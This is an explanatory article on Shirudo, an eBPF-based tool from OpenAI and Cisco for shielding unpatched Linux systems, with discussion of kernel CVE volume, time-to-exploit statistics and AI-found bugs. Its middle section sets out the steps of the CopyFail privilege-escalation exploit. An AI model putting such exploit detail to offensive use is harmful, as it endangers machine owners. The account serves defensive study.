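# Shirudo, the open-source shield from OpenAI and Cisco for unpatched Linux vulnerabilities

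## What is Shirudo?

Shirudo is an open-source security tool for Linux, the operating system on most internet servers. It loads small programs into a running machine. Each program blocks the behaviour that one security flaw depends on, which gives the machine some protection until its owner can install the real fix. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Cisco, which makes networking equipment, released Shirudo on 23 November 2026 and published its source code on GitHub. Cisco's share of the work came from its Isovalent division, whose engineers helped create eBPF, the Linux feature Shirudo is built on. The name is Japanese for "shield", and Zorz (2026), in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*, explains that each protection is also called a "shield".

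OpenAI and Cisco give Shirudo a similar purpose. OpenAI describes it as a runtime (software that acts on other programs while they run) for teams that need to protect Linux systems "while they roll out patches". Cisco (2026) says in its press release that defenders can start "before a permanent patch is in place", and without a reboot. *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, Isovalent's launch post by Thomas Graf and Liz Rice, says a mitigation can block the path a vulnerability needs, replace the faulty code with corrected code, or add monitoring that lets defenders notice an attack.

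The partners expect AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to do most of the writing. An agent studies a vulnerability, generates the protective code and tests it against an attack and under normal use. Zorz reports that a human operator approves a shield before it goes live, and Cisco likewise writes that people "keep the keys". Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*, therefore overstates the automation by describing the result as automatic protection. The launch announcements rely on one controlled test, in which a shield from OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped an attack on a running Elasticsearch search server. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, calls the project "not yet production-ready".

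Much of Shirudo's technology predates its launch. In 2022 Isovalent released Tetragon, an open-source tool that uses eBPF to watch what programs do on a Linux machine and stop them if necessary. Tetragon became the basis of Live Protect, a feature that mitigates vulnerabilities in Cisco's own products. Graf and Rice call Shirudo a rewrite of Tetragon for AI agents. Tetragon's users write rules in a policy language suited to human readers, whereas agents using Shirudo write code directly. Graf and Rice think this suits agents better, because agents generate code well and don't need simplifications that hide the machine's details. Cisco was already using eBPF to mitigate vulnerabilities, so its "industry-first" label for Shirudo should be read as covering only what it and OpenAI have added, a system in which agents write the blocking programs and machines fetch them in signed packages.

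Before the launch, three of the developers, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, showed the design to kernel programmers in *shirudo*, a set of slides for a developers' conference. They call the unit of delivery an upatch (for "micropatch") and define it as a signed set of related programs, data stores and metadata, typically with a single function. A shield is one sort of upatch, and another might only monitor network traffic. Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) lists other intended uses, such as confining AI agents to a sandbox or protecting embedded devices that are hard to update. The code carries the BSD 2-Clause licence, which lets anyone use and change it, including in commercial products. Wheatley reports that the partners regard Shirudo as the first part of a broader Secure Infrastructure Project, which aims to make the computers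 that run AI secure by design.

### Kernel, vulnerability, exploit, patch

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the machine's memory, files, network connections and all other programs. An ordinary program, such as a web server or a database, cannot read a file directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel fetches the data if the program has permission. The processor enforces this division by allowing only kernel code to carry out certain operations. An attacker who takes over the kernel therefore controls the whole machine, while one who takes over a web server gains only what that server could reach.

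A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Often it is a missing check. For example, code may read a length from an incoming message and copy that many bytes without checking that they fit, overwriting whatever lies beyond the space set aside for them. Publicly reported vulnerabilities receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by one name. Java4Shell, the flaw in the Java platform that the partners chose for their test, is CVE-2026-114938. A vulnerability can have a CVE number before anyone has a fix, and attackers may know of vulnerabilities that have no CVE number.

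An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do harm, such as running the attacker's commands. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability. In the example above, the patch would add the missing length check.

Installing a patch usually means restarting something. When a program starts, the kernel loads its code from disk into memory, and the processor runs that copy. An update replaces the file on disk, but the copy in memory keeps its flaw until the program restarts. Patching a database means restarting its service, and patching a library, which is code that many programs load, means restarting every program that uses it. Patching the kernel means rebooting the machine, which takes down everything running on it. Kernel live patching avoids the reboot for some kernel flaws by replacing the faulty functions in memory while the machine runs.

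The restart is also the last of several steps. The developers of the affected software write the patch, and the maintainers of each Linux distribution, such as Debian or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, adapt it and build packages. Then the machine's owner tests the package and finds a time to restart. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes the maintainers as a worldwide network of volunteers and companies that can struggle to keep up even in ideal conditions. Zorz says testing and deployment take days or weeks.

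The patch gap is the time between when a vulnerability becomes known or usable and when a given machine has the fix. Shirudo is meant to protect machines during this gap. An owner can sometimes protect a machine in the meantime by switching off the affected function, but Zorz points out that an attack and a normal request may use the same operation, so blocking that operation outright can take the service down.

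### eBPF

Most of Shirudo works through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs at set points inside the kernel without changing or restarting it. eBPF is named after the Berkeley Packet Filter, an older tool for picking out network packets, but it now has many uses beyond networking. Developers use "BPF" and "eBPF" interchangeably. For flaws that eBPF cannot reach well, Shirudo can also alter the code of Java applications.

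Graf and Rice trace eBPF to a problem much like the one Shirudo addresses. As Linux spread, every new requirement meant changing the kernel. Each change had to be coded, released and packaged before users got it, and it put at risk the stability they wanted. With eBPF, people could add behaviour to a running kernel. Wheatley compares it to JavaScript in a web browser, where a page can bring its own script and the browser can run it without a restart.

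An eBPF program goes through four steps:

1. A programmer or an AI agent writes the program, usually in a restricted form of the C language. A compiler turns it into bytecode, a set of simple instructions that the kernel can translate for whatever processor the machine has.
2. A loader passes the bytecode to the kernel. There the verifier, the part of the kernel that checks eBPF programs for safety, accepts or rejects it.
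3. The kernel translates the accepted bytecode, and the loader attaches the program to a hook. A hook is a point in running code where an eBPF program can observe or decide what happens next. Most kernel functions offer one, and so do the places where the kernel settles whether to permit an operation.
4. From then on the program runs every time execution reaches the hook. It examines the data available there, such as the arguments of the function, and returns a result. At some hooks it can only record what it sees. At others its result determines whether the operation goes ahead.

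The program starts afresh on each run, so it stores anything it needs to keep in a map, a data store in kernel memory that persists between runs. Ordinary programs with the right permissions can read maps too. Fastabend and colleagues give the example of a network shield whose map counts the connections it allowed and those it denied. Monitoring software collects both counts so that administrators can see whether the shield is doing anything.

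The verifier is necessary because nothing contains a mistake inside the kernel. A bad memory access in a web server crashes the web server, while the same error in the kernel can crash the machine or open it to an attacker. Before a program first runs, the verifier checks the paths it could take and tracks what each value could be at each step. It gives two guarantees.

The verifier checks, among other things, that the program makes no unsafe memory access. If a program looks up a map entry that doesn't exist, the lookup returns an empty pointer, an address that leads nowhere. The verifier rejects any program that uses the result of a lookup without first testing whether it is empty. Similarly, a program that reads the tenth byte of a network packet must first check that the packet is at least ten bytes long.

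The other guarantee is that the program terminates. A program that ran forever at a hook would freeze whatever was waiting for it, possibly the whole machine. The verifier accepts a loop only if it can prove that the loop ends, and it rejects any program it has not finished checking after analyzing a million instructions. Both guarantees assume that the verifier has no bugs. By Linux 6.11, the verifier had grown to more than 22,000 lines of code, and attackers have found ways past it.

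The verifier does not check whether the program's decision is right. For example, a program at the hook where the kernel opens files could refuse every request. It would pass because it touches no forbidden memory and finishes at once, but it would make the machine useless. A program that permits every request would also pass, though it would protect nothing. A good shield needs a condition that blocks the exploit and allows legitimate use. Checking this requires tests with real attacks and real traffic, and someone to judge the results.

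### One vulnerability, from disclosure to patch

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday morning in the kernel code for a rarely used type of network message, where the code accepts a length without checking it. The kernel's developers release a patch the same day, and exploits are circulating by the evening. A company with two thousand servers has to wait until Wednesday for its distribution to package the patch, and then needs three weeks to test it and reboot the servers in batches. In the meantime, its security team acts as the operator, Shirudo's term for the party that builds, signs and publishes upatches. On Monday afternoon, the team's AI agent reads the kernel patch and writes a reproducer, a test program that triggers the vulnerability. It then drafts a shield, an eBPF program that runs at a hook ahead of the faulty code and refuses any such message whose length exceeds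 the space available. The team tests the shield against the reproducer and ordinary traffic, then approves it. The remaining steps follow the sequence in *Shirudo* (Bisi, 2026). The operator builds the upatch, signs it and publishes it to a registry, an online store for software packages. Each server (a target, in Shirudo's terms) fetches the package, verifies it and loads the shield, and a security chip in the server records the loading. By Tuesday morning, all two thousand servers refuse the malicious message, although their running kernels still contain the flaw. Over the next three weeks, they reboot into the patched kernel, and the operator withdraws the shield.

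The company in this story waited for the kernel patch because the patch showed its agent where the flaw was, but it could have started sooner. Blocking a dangerous message takes less knowledge than repairing the faulty code, so a team that has a working exploit and has located the faulty function can write a shield before the developers agree on a repair. A defender still has to know about the vulnerability first. Wheatley writes that Shirudo can block attacks on unknown vulnerabilities. A shield for one specific flaw cannot do this, but general restrictions might, such as a sandbox that denies a program all network access. Wheatley also writes that agents deploy signed shields in milliseconds, which is plausible only for loading a shield that has already been written, tested and approved.

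Shirudo is a stopgap for use "between deploy-cycles", as Fastabend and colleagues put it, meaning between one scheduled round of updates and the next. In a statement quoted by Zorz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained that "finding a bug today doesn't mean you can patch every system tomorrow", and spoke of protecting systems while teams build and roll out a fix. Linuxiac notes that Shirudo does not replace software updates. Bisi, a practitioner who had so far tried only Isovalent's online lab, also calls it "not a replacement for patching". *Shirudo* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, uses the word *rustines*, the rubber patches glued over bicycle punctures, and adds that these have yet to be tested in the real world.

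## Why is ordinary patching thought to be too slow?

OpenAI and Cisco argue that fixes now come out faster than companies can install them, and that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities before a fix exists. They expect AI to make both problems worse. Most of their argument relies on a few numbers, some better supported than others.

### The flood of kernel fixes

The slides by Fastabend and colleagues open with the line "~50 per week => ~33 per day", which seems to describe a rise over time in the number of Linux kernel CVEs fixed, from about 7 a day to 33. They credit a talk that Greg Kroah-Hartman gave in September 2026 at Kernel Recipes, a developers' conference in Paris. Kroah-Hartman co-maintains the long-term kernels, release branches that keep receiving fixes after a version ships. The line doesn't state its unit, which is CVEs fixed according to Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads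 Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026), which relays an account of the talk from the Linux news site LWN. The line doesn't give dates either, but Kroah-Hartman's running totals suggest the rise was from 2025 to 2026. The kernel project assigned 2,667 CVEs in 2025, or about 51 a week, and 9,787 in 2026 by 30 November, or about 29 a day.

The daily figure is an average, and the number of CVEs published varies widely from day to day. In July, the project published 432 kernel CVEs in about 31 hours, after little more than 40 earlier in the month, as Jan Schaumann of the network company Akamai pointed out on an Openwall (2026) mailing list. In May, Kroah-Hartman put the rate at around 13 a day, LinuxTeck's *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (2026) reports. If that rate held for the first months of the year, the project must have averaged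 about 40 a day since then to reach its November total.

A kernel CVE can be minor, though. The kernel project has issued its own CVE numbers since February 2024, and Johnson and Bouron (2026), in *Kernel CVEs at AWS Scale*, date the "flood" of disclosures from then, well before the latest jump. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that any bug fix can get a CVE number if the bug affects confidentiality, integrity or availability (who can read data, who can change it, and whether the machine keeps working). Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes the Linux news site Phoronix, which found that most of the new CVEs are lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure driver code. Many servers never use that code, but Fastabend and colleagues complain that distributions turn on every possible kernel option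 for compatibility, so it is often present anyway.

The Russian site Linux.org.ru, in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), reports an average of about 500 CVEs per release for Linux 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from 7.0 and more than 1,500 in 7.2. These figures count the flaws that developers fixed during each release cycle, whenever they first got into the code, so the rise also doesn't mean that new kernels are worse than old ones. In a social media thread about the graph, Kroah-Hartman joked that "some random tools got a bit better in finding bugs". For someone running servers, an old flaw is at least as serious as a new one, and may be more so because it has had time to spread to more machines. LinuxTeck notes that three serious kernel flaws that researchers found with AI tools in spring 2026 affected versions from 4.14 to 6.19.12.

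### How long installation takes

Companies rarely update all their machines at once. In a staged rollout, they update a few, watch for faults, and then move on to larger groups. Each group may have to wait for a maintenance window, an agreed period when a service may go down. Bisi also names other sources of delay, including dependency checks, formal approval of changes, and appliances that belong to outside vendors.

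One example in the slides is Cloudflare, whose worldwide network delivers and protects websites. It updates and reboots its edge machines, which handle visitors' traffic, on a four-week cycle. If the reboots are spread evenly, a finished fix takes an average of two weeks to reach a machine and four weeks to reach the last one. At 33 a day, the kernel project fixes more than 900 further CVEs in four weeks.

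Four weeks is Cloudflare's routine schedule, and the slides don't show how fast the company could reboot everything in an emergency. When a serious kernel flaw called CopyFail became public in spring 2026, Cloudflare used a quicker method, an eBPF program that blocked the flaw across its machines in 26 to 30 hours. Fastabend and colleagues consider even 24 hours too long for a critical bug and want protection in far less. They give no figures for other companies. Wheatley reports Graf's estimate that a major vulnerability takes "weeks or even months" to deal with, but this includes writing the fix as well as installing it, and no data accompanies the estimate.

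Schaumann concluded from the July batch that ranking kernel fixes one by one is no longer feasible. According to SC Media, he suggested either dealing with critical flaws as they emerge or updating every machine weekly, but conceded that long testing and contractual obligations make this hard for large organizations. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that companies everywhere need to rethink their software updates, which they have "woefully ignored". At Kernel Recipes, he called people's failure to update a bigger problem than the speed of exploits.

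Fastabend and colleagues disagree, saying that simply rolling out new kernels across a large set of machines is "not feasible anymore". The disagreement depends on cost, but neither side gives evidence on it. If Kroah-Hartman is right, a company could close much of its patch gap by testing and rebooting more often, without any new tool. But even a weekly cycle would leave some machines exposed for days, so shields would still be useful against the most dangerous flaws.

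### Can the time to exploitation be negative?

Wheatley quotes Graf as saying that "the mean time to exploitation has become negative", by which Graf means that attackers exploit a growing number of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. Graf names no dataset, but the likely source is Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report from Google Cloud's incident-response business. In the launch post, Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, gives an estimated mean of minus seven days and explains that exploitation now routinely happens before a patch is released.

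A vulnerability's time to exploit is the number of days from the release of its patch to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack comes first. Suppose attackers first exploit four flaws 2, 5, 8 and 10 days after the patch, and a fifth flaw 60 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, although four of the five attacks came after the patch. The median, or middle value, is plus five. A negative mean can thus come from a few flaws that attackers used in secret long before the patch, and it doesn't show that most attacks precede the patch.

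The sources also use different starting points. Kutscher counts from the patch, while Graf refers to public disclosure, and the two can be weeks apart when a flaw becomes known before developers have a fix. Rupture Brief Tech measures from a flaw's discovery to a working exploit, and gives the latest value as seven days rather than minus seven.

The fall in mean time to exploit is clearer than the individual values. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* (slides, August 2026) lists 63 days for 2018, 32 for 2020, 5 for 2024 and minus 7 for 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* attributes the 63 days to Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The security firm Suzu Labs, in *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), writes that the measure crossed zero in 2024, which conflicts with Kroah-Hartman's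 5 days for that year. Kroah-Hartman also gives the wrong year for the last value, since Mandiant based its report on investigations from January to December 2025.

The average depends even more on which vulnerabilities it includes. It leaves out the great majority of CVEs, because a flaw that nobody exploits has no time to exploit. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, and its clients' attackers are probably more capable than most. Kutscher links the negative figure to espionage groups that target virtual private network devices and routers, which often can't run ordinary security software. The mean for flaws in ordinary Linux servers could be quite different. And if attackers first exploit a flaw two years after its patch, any average taken before then omits that long delay, so the average for recent vulnerabilities looks shorter than it will in the end.

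The figure also doesn't measure the effect of AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most of the evidence that AI finds vulnerabilities faster dates from 2026.

A negative time to exploit is an awkward argument for Shirudo, because defenders can't shield against a particular flaw, or patch it, until they know about it. A shield can only shorten the exposure after that point, though attacks do continue. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software that at least two groups exploited before there was a patch, and three more exploited after the patches came out. If a shield had existed for SharePoint, it could have protected machines against the later groups while their owners were still installing the update.

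### What AI tools have found

Before June 2026, Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month. It published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *There's only so much code* (Dontje and Younan, 2026) attributes the increase to AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which are working through decades of old code. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that the number of new CVEs across all software had passed 70,000 by the end of September, up 105% on the year before. All three authors work at Talos, Cisco's threat research group.

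These totals don't separate AI discoveries from others, a limit Rupture Brief Tech also notes for the kernel's 9,787 CVEs. Individual records provide more direct evidence. The Russian report lists four Intel graphics driver CVEs whose entries credit "AI-assisted static analysis", with confirmation from Intel's security staff. TechSpot (2026) writes that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Kroah-Hartman's August slides cite an anonymous case study in which a search of 200 targets took three days, cost $10,000 in model use and produced 108 verified critical findings, or less than $100 each. Fastabend and colleagues also quote a technical report, labelled "Hugging Face", on AI agents that combined several new flaws to gain wider access to computer systems.

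According to a comment reproduced in LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, the kernel's security mailing list used to receive two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week as worthless AI-generated reports came in, and since the start of 2026 it has been five to ten a day. Most of the reports are now correct, and the list has had to bring in more maintainers.

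Some batches are worse. Kroah-Hartman, whose talk Kernel Recipes (2026) summed up as "DON'T PANIC", went through the raw data behind a claim that Mythos had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities. According to Rupture Brief Tech's summary, 24 reports gave no detail beyond a crash, 14 described things that weren't bugs, three relied on made-up data, and 15 described real bugs that developers had already fixed. Another 26 needed attention, but six of those were duplicates and others fell outside the kernel's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to resist. (The categories add up to more than 79, which Kroah-Hartman blamed on the models' arithmetic.) Ten real fixes remained, about as many patches as the kernel project merges in an hour.

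This is good evidence against trusting a model's list without checking it, but weaker evidence against the partners' argument. The 15 bugs that developers had already fixed may still be open on machines that haven't installed the update, and Shirudo is meant for those machines.

A stronger objection is that known exploitation has grown much more slowly than the number of CVEs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Rosendahl found that the list grew by 37% in a year, compared with 105% for all CVEs. The list had grown by 30% the year before. Dontje and Younan knew of exploitation for only three of September's 975 Microsoft advisories. These figures may leave out undetected attacks, but they are evidence against treating every new CVE as an emergency.

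Rosendahl's breakdown of the list also bears on Graf's claim. Of the exploited flaws with a 2026 number, 29% went onto the list the day they were published, barely more than in 2025. Attacks before disclosure have therefore increased in number, but only slightly as a share. A third of the exploited flaws date from 2025 or earlier, which Rosendahl takes as a sign of a patch gap. For many of these, the gap has probably lasted months or years, far longer than a four-week reboot cycle. Owners who have neglected updates for that long may be slow to adopt shields too.

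Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, warned people who report bugs that if they found one with AI, "the chances are somebody else found it too", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'*. Duplicates inflate the number of reports. But if several honest researchers find the same flaw within days, an attacker with similar tools may find it too, so keeping it secret until the patch is ready protects users less than it used to. Publishing the patch is also risky because attackers can use AI to analyze patches faster, as Dontje and Younan note.

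Forecasts differ on how long the flood will last. Fastabend and colleagues don't expect it to end "any time soon", and Kroah-Hartman predicts in his slides "a rough 18 months" from August 2026. By November, Torvalds thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Dontje and Younan expect the numbers to fall once developers have cleared the backlog of old flaws and check new code with AI before release. That would weaken the argument based on volume, but a company that reboots monthly would still need protection from the next flaw that attackers exploit within days.

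### From finding flaws to installing fixes

Bisi concludes that the bottleneck is moving from finding flaws to getting rid of them. For the Linux kernel, much of that work falls on the people who run the machines. The kernel project can merge ten patches in an hour, but a company may need weeks to install one. Smaller open-source projects may get stuck earlier, because they have too few people to check reports and write fixes.

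If the partners are right, finding more flaws helps defenders little unless they can also act on them sooner. Attackers will probably use very few of the 900 or so kernel CVEs that developers fix during a four-week cycle, so defenders don't need a shield for each one. A security team has to pick out those few early and block them within hours, on machines it can't yet reboot.

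## How does a shield stop an attack on a running system?

An attack takes several steps, and a shield needs to interrupt only one of them. Graf and Rice list three options for a mitigation, which can block the attack, replace the faulty code or only add visibility. The hooks near a given kernel flaw determine which of these are possible. For example, an attack on CopyFail, the flaw Cloudflare blocked with an eBPF program in spring 2026, passes several hooks before it reaches the faulty code.

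### The CopyFail attack

CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431) let anyone who could run a program on a Linux machine become root, the administrator account with full control. It became public on 29 April 2026, and two working exploits were circulating by the end of that day, according to MacDonald's *Closing the AF_ALG Window*.

The flaw connects two ordinary kernel features, the page cache and AF_ALG. When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy of the contents in the page cache, in memory, and gives the same copy to every program that opens the file later. AF_ALG is an interface that lets programs ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data through a socket, the same kind of channel they use for network connections. Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, trace the flaw to a 2017 optimization. The kernel began to decrypt data in place to avoid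 copying it, but nothing forced each algorithm to stay inside the memory meant for its output.

The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker's program opens an AF_ALG socket, which requires no special rights.
2. It binds the socket to an algorithm, meaning that it picks the algorithm the socket will use. The exploit picks one named authencesn.
3. It sends four bytes of its choice, then hands over part of a file with a system call named splice. For speed, splice passes a reference to the page cache instead of a copy of the data.
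4. It requests the decrypted result. The kernel runs authencesn, which writes the four bytes just past the end of its output, into the cached copy of the file. The decryption then fails with an error, but the four bytes stay.

The attacker can target any position in any file they are allowed to read. The default exploit targets su, a standard program that runs with root's rights no matter who starts it, and repeats the write until the cached copy contains the attacker's code. The other exploit MacDonald describes needs only one write, which changes the attacker's user number in the password file from 1234 to 0000, root's number.

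### How far "replace" goes

eBPF can block and it can watch, but it can't swap the body of an arbitrary kernel function for a corrected one. The nearest it comes is to skip certain functions and supply a result in their place.

In Java applications, Shirudo's upatches do perform the replacement that Graf and Rice mention, and the Java4Shell test used it. Bisi, who read the project's documentation, describes these Java upatches as separate from the eBPF ones, which block or observe.

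Shirudo's eBPF shields don't replace kernel functions or use live patches to create new hooks. Against CopyFail, such a shield could block access to the faulty decryption code or report its use, but it couldn't repair the code. Some developers outside the project have combined eBPF with kernel live patching, which replaces kernel functions. Sample code from Meta, *samples/livepatch* (2026), replaces one kernel function with a version that takes its output from an eBPF program. Shao (2026), in *livepatch*, describes an employer that uses live patches to create stable eBPF hooks, though Linux had not yet accepted the proposals for this.

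### BPF LSM hooks

LSM stands for Linux Security Modules, a set of hooks at the places where the kernel decides whether to permit an operation, such as opening a file or binding a socket. BPF LSM lets an eBPF program take part in that decision. The program receives the operation's arguments and the return value of any eBPF program that ran before it. It returns 0 to permit the operation or an error code to refuse it.

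The Linux kernel documentation includes an example eBPF program for the hook that runs when a program tries to change the access permissions of its own memory. The eBPF program checks whether the memory is in the heap, the area where programs keep much of their working data. If it is, the eBPF program returns the error code for "operation not permitted", and the kernel blocks the change.

To find the heap, the example reads the kernel's internal data structures, whose layout varies between kernel versions. The compiler therefore records which fields the program reads, and Linux adjusts their positions when the program loads. This often lets one shield work on many kernel versions.

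A BPF LSM program can refuse an operation that the kernel would otherwise allow, but it can't allow one that the ordinary checks have refused, and it can't correct a bad argument and let the call continue.

LSM hooks cover the first two steps of the CopyFail attack. When the program opens the socket, a shield can identify it as an AF_ALG socket but can't read which algorithm it will use, because the program doesn't specify one until it binds the socket. At that point, the shield can read the algorithm's name as well.

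The main limit is that many kernel subsystems, including device drivers and parts of the networking code, lack the hooks a shield needs. Protopopov works at Isovalent, which helped build Shirudo, and acknowledges this in *Scaling BPF LSM hooks and error injection across the kernel* (2026). LWN's *Shielding running kernels against exploits with BPF* (2026), a report on a talk by Fastabend, likewise says the technique won't be fully effective until the kernel gains more hooks.

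When the kernel has no hook for an operation, a program can sometimes use a related hook instead. Cloudflare once wanted to stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces, isolated environments in which a user can hold rights they lack elsewhere. The kernel had no hook for that operation, so Cloudflare's engineers used the one that runs whenever the kernel prepares new credentials, and their program checked which system call had triggered it. Because the kernel prepares credentials for many reasons, the program also ran on much unrelated activity, which it had to allow.

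A refusal can do damage if the surrounding kernel code isn't written to handle one. Mei (2026), in *Improper Validation of xfrm_decode_session BPF Hook Return Value leading to Kernel Crash*, reported that returning anything other than 0 from one LSM hook in the network encryption code crashes the whole machine. The verifier had accepted the BPF program because the program itself did nothing unsafe.

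An operator can attach a BPF LSM program to a single control group, a set of processes such as one container, to limit any disruption to that group. This reverses the usual meaning of the program's return values, so that 0 refuses an action and 1 permits it, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*. A human or an AI agent could easily confuse the two conventions, and a program that always returns 0, which is normally harmless, would block everything at that hook when attached to a control group.

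Finally, some machines don't have BPF LSM switched on. It must be compiled into the kernel and be on the list of security modules that start at boot. *Linux Security Module (LSM)*, an online tutorial from Engineering Everything with eBPF, shows how to add it to that list, which takes a reboot. A company that wants shields to avoid emergency reboots may therefore need to reboot once in advance.

### Overriding a function's result

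A second type of eBPF program, fmod_ret (short for "modify return"), attaches to a kernel function, runs just before it, and can read its arguments. If the program returns 0, the function runs as usual. If it returns anything else, the kernel skips the function and passes that value to the caller as the function's result.

BPF LSM uses the same mechanism. *KRSI Updates and Progress*, a slide deck by its developers, shows that each LSM hook contains a nearly empty function that exists only so eBPF programs can change its result. Skipping such a function is harmless, which may not be true of one that does real work.

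Skipping a kernel function could crash the machine or open a new vulnerability if the function's caller depends on its work. For example, a function may take a lock on some data and leave its caller to release it. If a shield skips the function, the caller releases a lock that was never taken, and two parts of the kernel may then change the same data at once. Similarly, if a shield skips a function that fills in a record, the caller may use an empty record.

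For this reason, Linux permits fmod_ret only on the LSM functions and on functions that kernel developers have marked ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION. They created that mark for testing, to identify functions that a tester can force to fail because their callers handle the error. The marked functions include the entry points of system calls, but Protopopov calls the list short, and it includes few functions deep inside a subsystem.

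Against CopyFail, an fmod_ret program could make the system call that opens an AF_ALG socket fail. It would be less reliable at the bind system call, because the algorithm's name is still in the attacker's own memory when that call begins, and a second thread of the attacker's program could change the name after the shield has read it. The LSM hook runs after the kernel has made its own copy of the name, which the attacker can't alter. The function that performs the four-byte write isn't on the list.

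Fastabend and colleagues list expanding fmod_ret as a next step, which they would do by changing how the kernel is built. This would let shields refuse operations much closer to a flaw. But a machine must boot a kernel with the extra hooks to use them, so the change won't help protect the older kernels that companies are struggling to replace.

### Kprobes

A kprobe can attach almost anywhere in the kernel. The kernel saves the instruction at the chosen address and puts a breakpoint in its place. When the processor reaches the breakpoint, the kernel runs the attached eBPF program, then the saved instruction runs and normal execution resumes.

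The program can read a function's arguments at the start of the function, when they are in known registers (small storage slots inside the processor). If it runs at an offset, a set number of bytes into the function, it can read intermediate values, such as a length the function has just calculated. It can also follow pointers from there to other kernel memory. For CopyFail, a kprobe next to the faulty write could detect an actual overrun by comparing the position of the write with the end of the output.

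It couldn't prevent the overrun, though. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* describes kprobes as the most generic way to redirect running code, but that applies to kernel modules, which may change the registers. An eBPF program at a kprobe may only read them, except that it can override a function's result at the start of the function if the function is marked ALLOW_ERROR_INJECTION.

The program can also send a signal that kills the offending process. A signal takes effect when the process is about to leave the kernel, and by then the four bytes are already in the page cache. Killing the process might still stop the exploit that rewrites su, which needs many writes. It would be too late to protect the password file, because the attacker could log in again.

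An offset also ties the program to one exact kernel build. A different compiler version or configuration option, or a one-line fix earlier in the function, can move every later instruction and put the length in another register. Linux can adjust the positions of data fields when a program loads, but not positions in code. If the old offset now falls in the middle of an instruction, the kernel may reject the attachment. It is worse if the offset falls on a valid but unrelated instruction, because the program then loads without an error and checks the wrong number.

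Fastabend and colleagues therefore call the build ID "critical" for upatches that use an offset. This fingerprint, stored in the kernel file, lets a target check that a program matches its running kernel. A company running ten kernel builds may need ten versions of such an upatch.

Kprobes are sometimes unavailable too. Compilers often inline short functions, copying their instructions into each caller, so there is no separate function start for a kprobe to attach to. The kernel also forbids kprobes on certain functions, such as those that handle the breakpoints. Both kinds of failure may have affected the developers' first trial of AI-written detectors.

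A kprobe also can't attach to a function in a module, a piece of the kernel that loads on demand, until that module is in memory. CopyFail's faulty code, for example, is in a module named algif_aead, which the kernel on many systems loads when a program first binds a socket of the right type. The kprobe may therefore fail to attach on a machine where an attacker can still load the faulty code by starting the attack. The LSM hook for binding sockets is in the core of the kernel, so it is there from the start.

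### Cloudflare's shield

Cloudflare was still exposed to CopyFail a month after Linux's developers fixed it in the newest version of the kernel, because nobody had yet added the fix to the long-term version that most of Cloudflare's servers ran.

Its engineers first tried the remedy that CopyFail's discoverers recommended, which was to remove the algif_aead module and prevent it from loading again. When they did this in a test data centre on the evening of 29 April, it conflicted with other software that relied on the kernel's encryption, so they undid the change before it reached any production server.

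Overnight they drafted an eBPF program for the LSM hook that runs when a program binds a socket. As Arges and colleagues describe it, the eBPF program permits the call if the socket isn't an AF_ALG socket. If it is, the eBPF program permits the call only if the path of the calling program's file is on an allow-list of programs known to use these sockets legitimately. Refusing the call stops the attack at its second step, before the faulty code runs.

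Engineers could check that a server was protected without running the exploit. They tried to bind a socket to authencesn from a program that wasn't on the allowlist, and on a protected server this failed with a permission error. The error confirms that the shield blocks the exploit's route to the flaw, but not whether the kernel still has it, since a repaired kernel would permit the same call.

Fastabend and colleagues report that covering the fleet took 26 to 30 hours. That fits this timeline if they counted from disclosure, at 16:00 UTC on 29 April. The work would then have ended between 18:00 and 22:00 the next day, and Arges and colleagues report that the rollout took place that evening. Teams began to assess the servers about five hours after disclosure. Drafting the program took the night, testing it took the morning, and a survey of who used AF_ALG took the afternoon.

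An AI agent could have saved most of the night by writing the program in minutes. The survey and the staged rollout would still have taken hours, because they depend on what thousands of servers are doing. Speeding those up requires better delivery and monitoring, both of which Arges and colleagues plan to improve.

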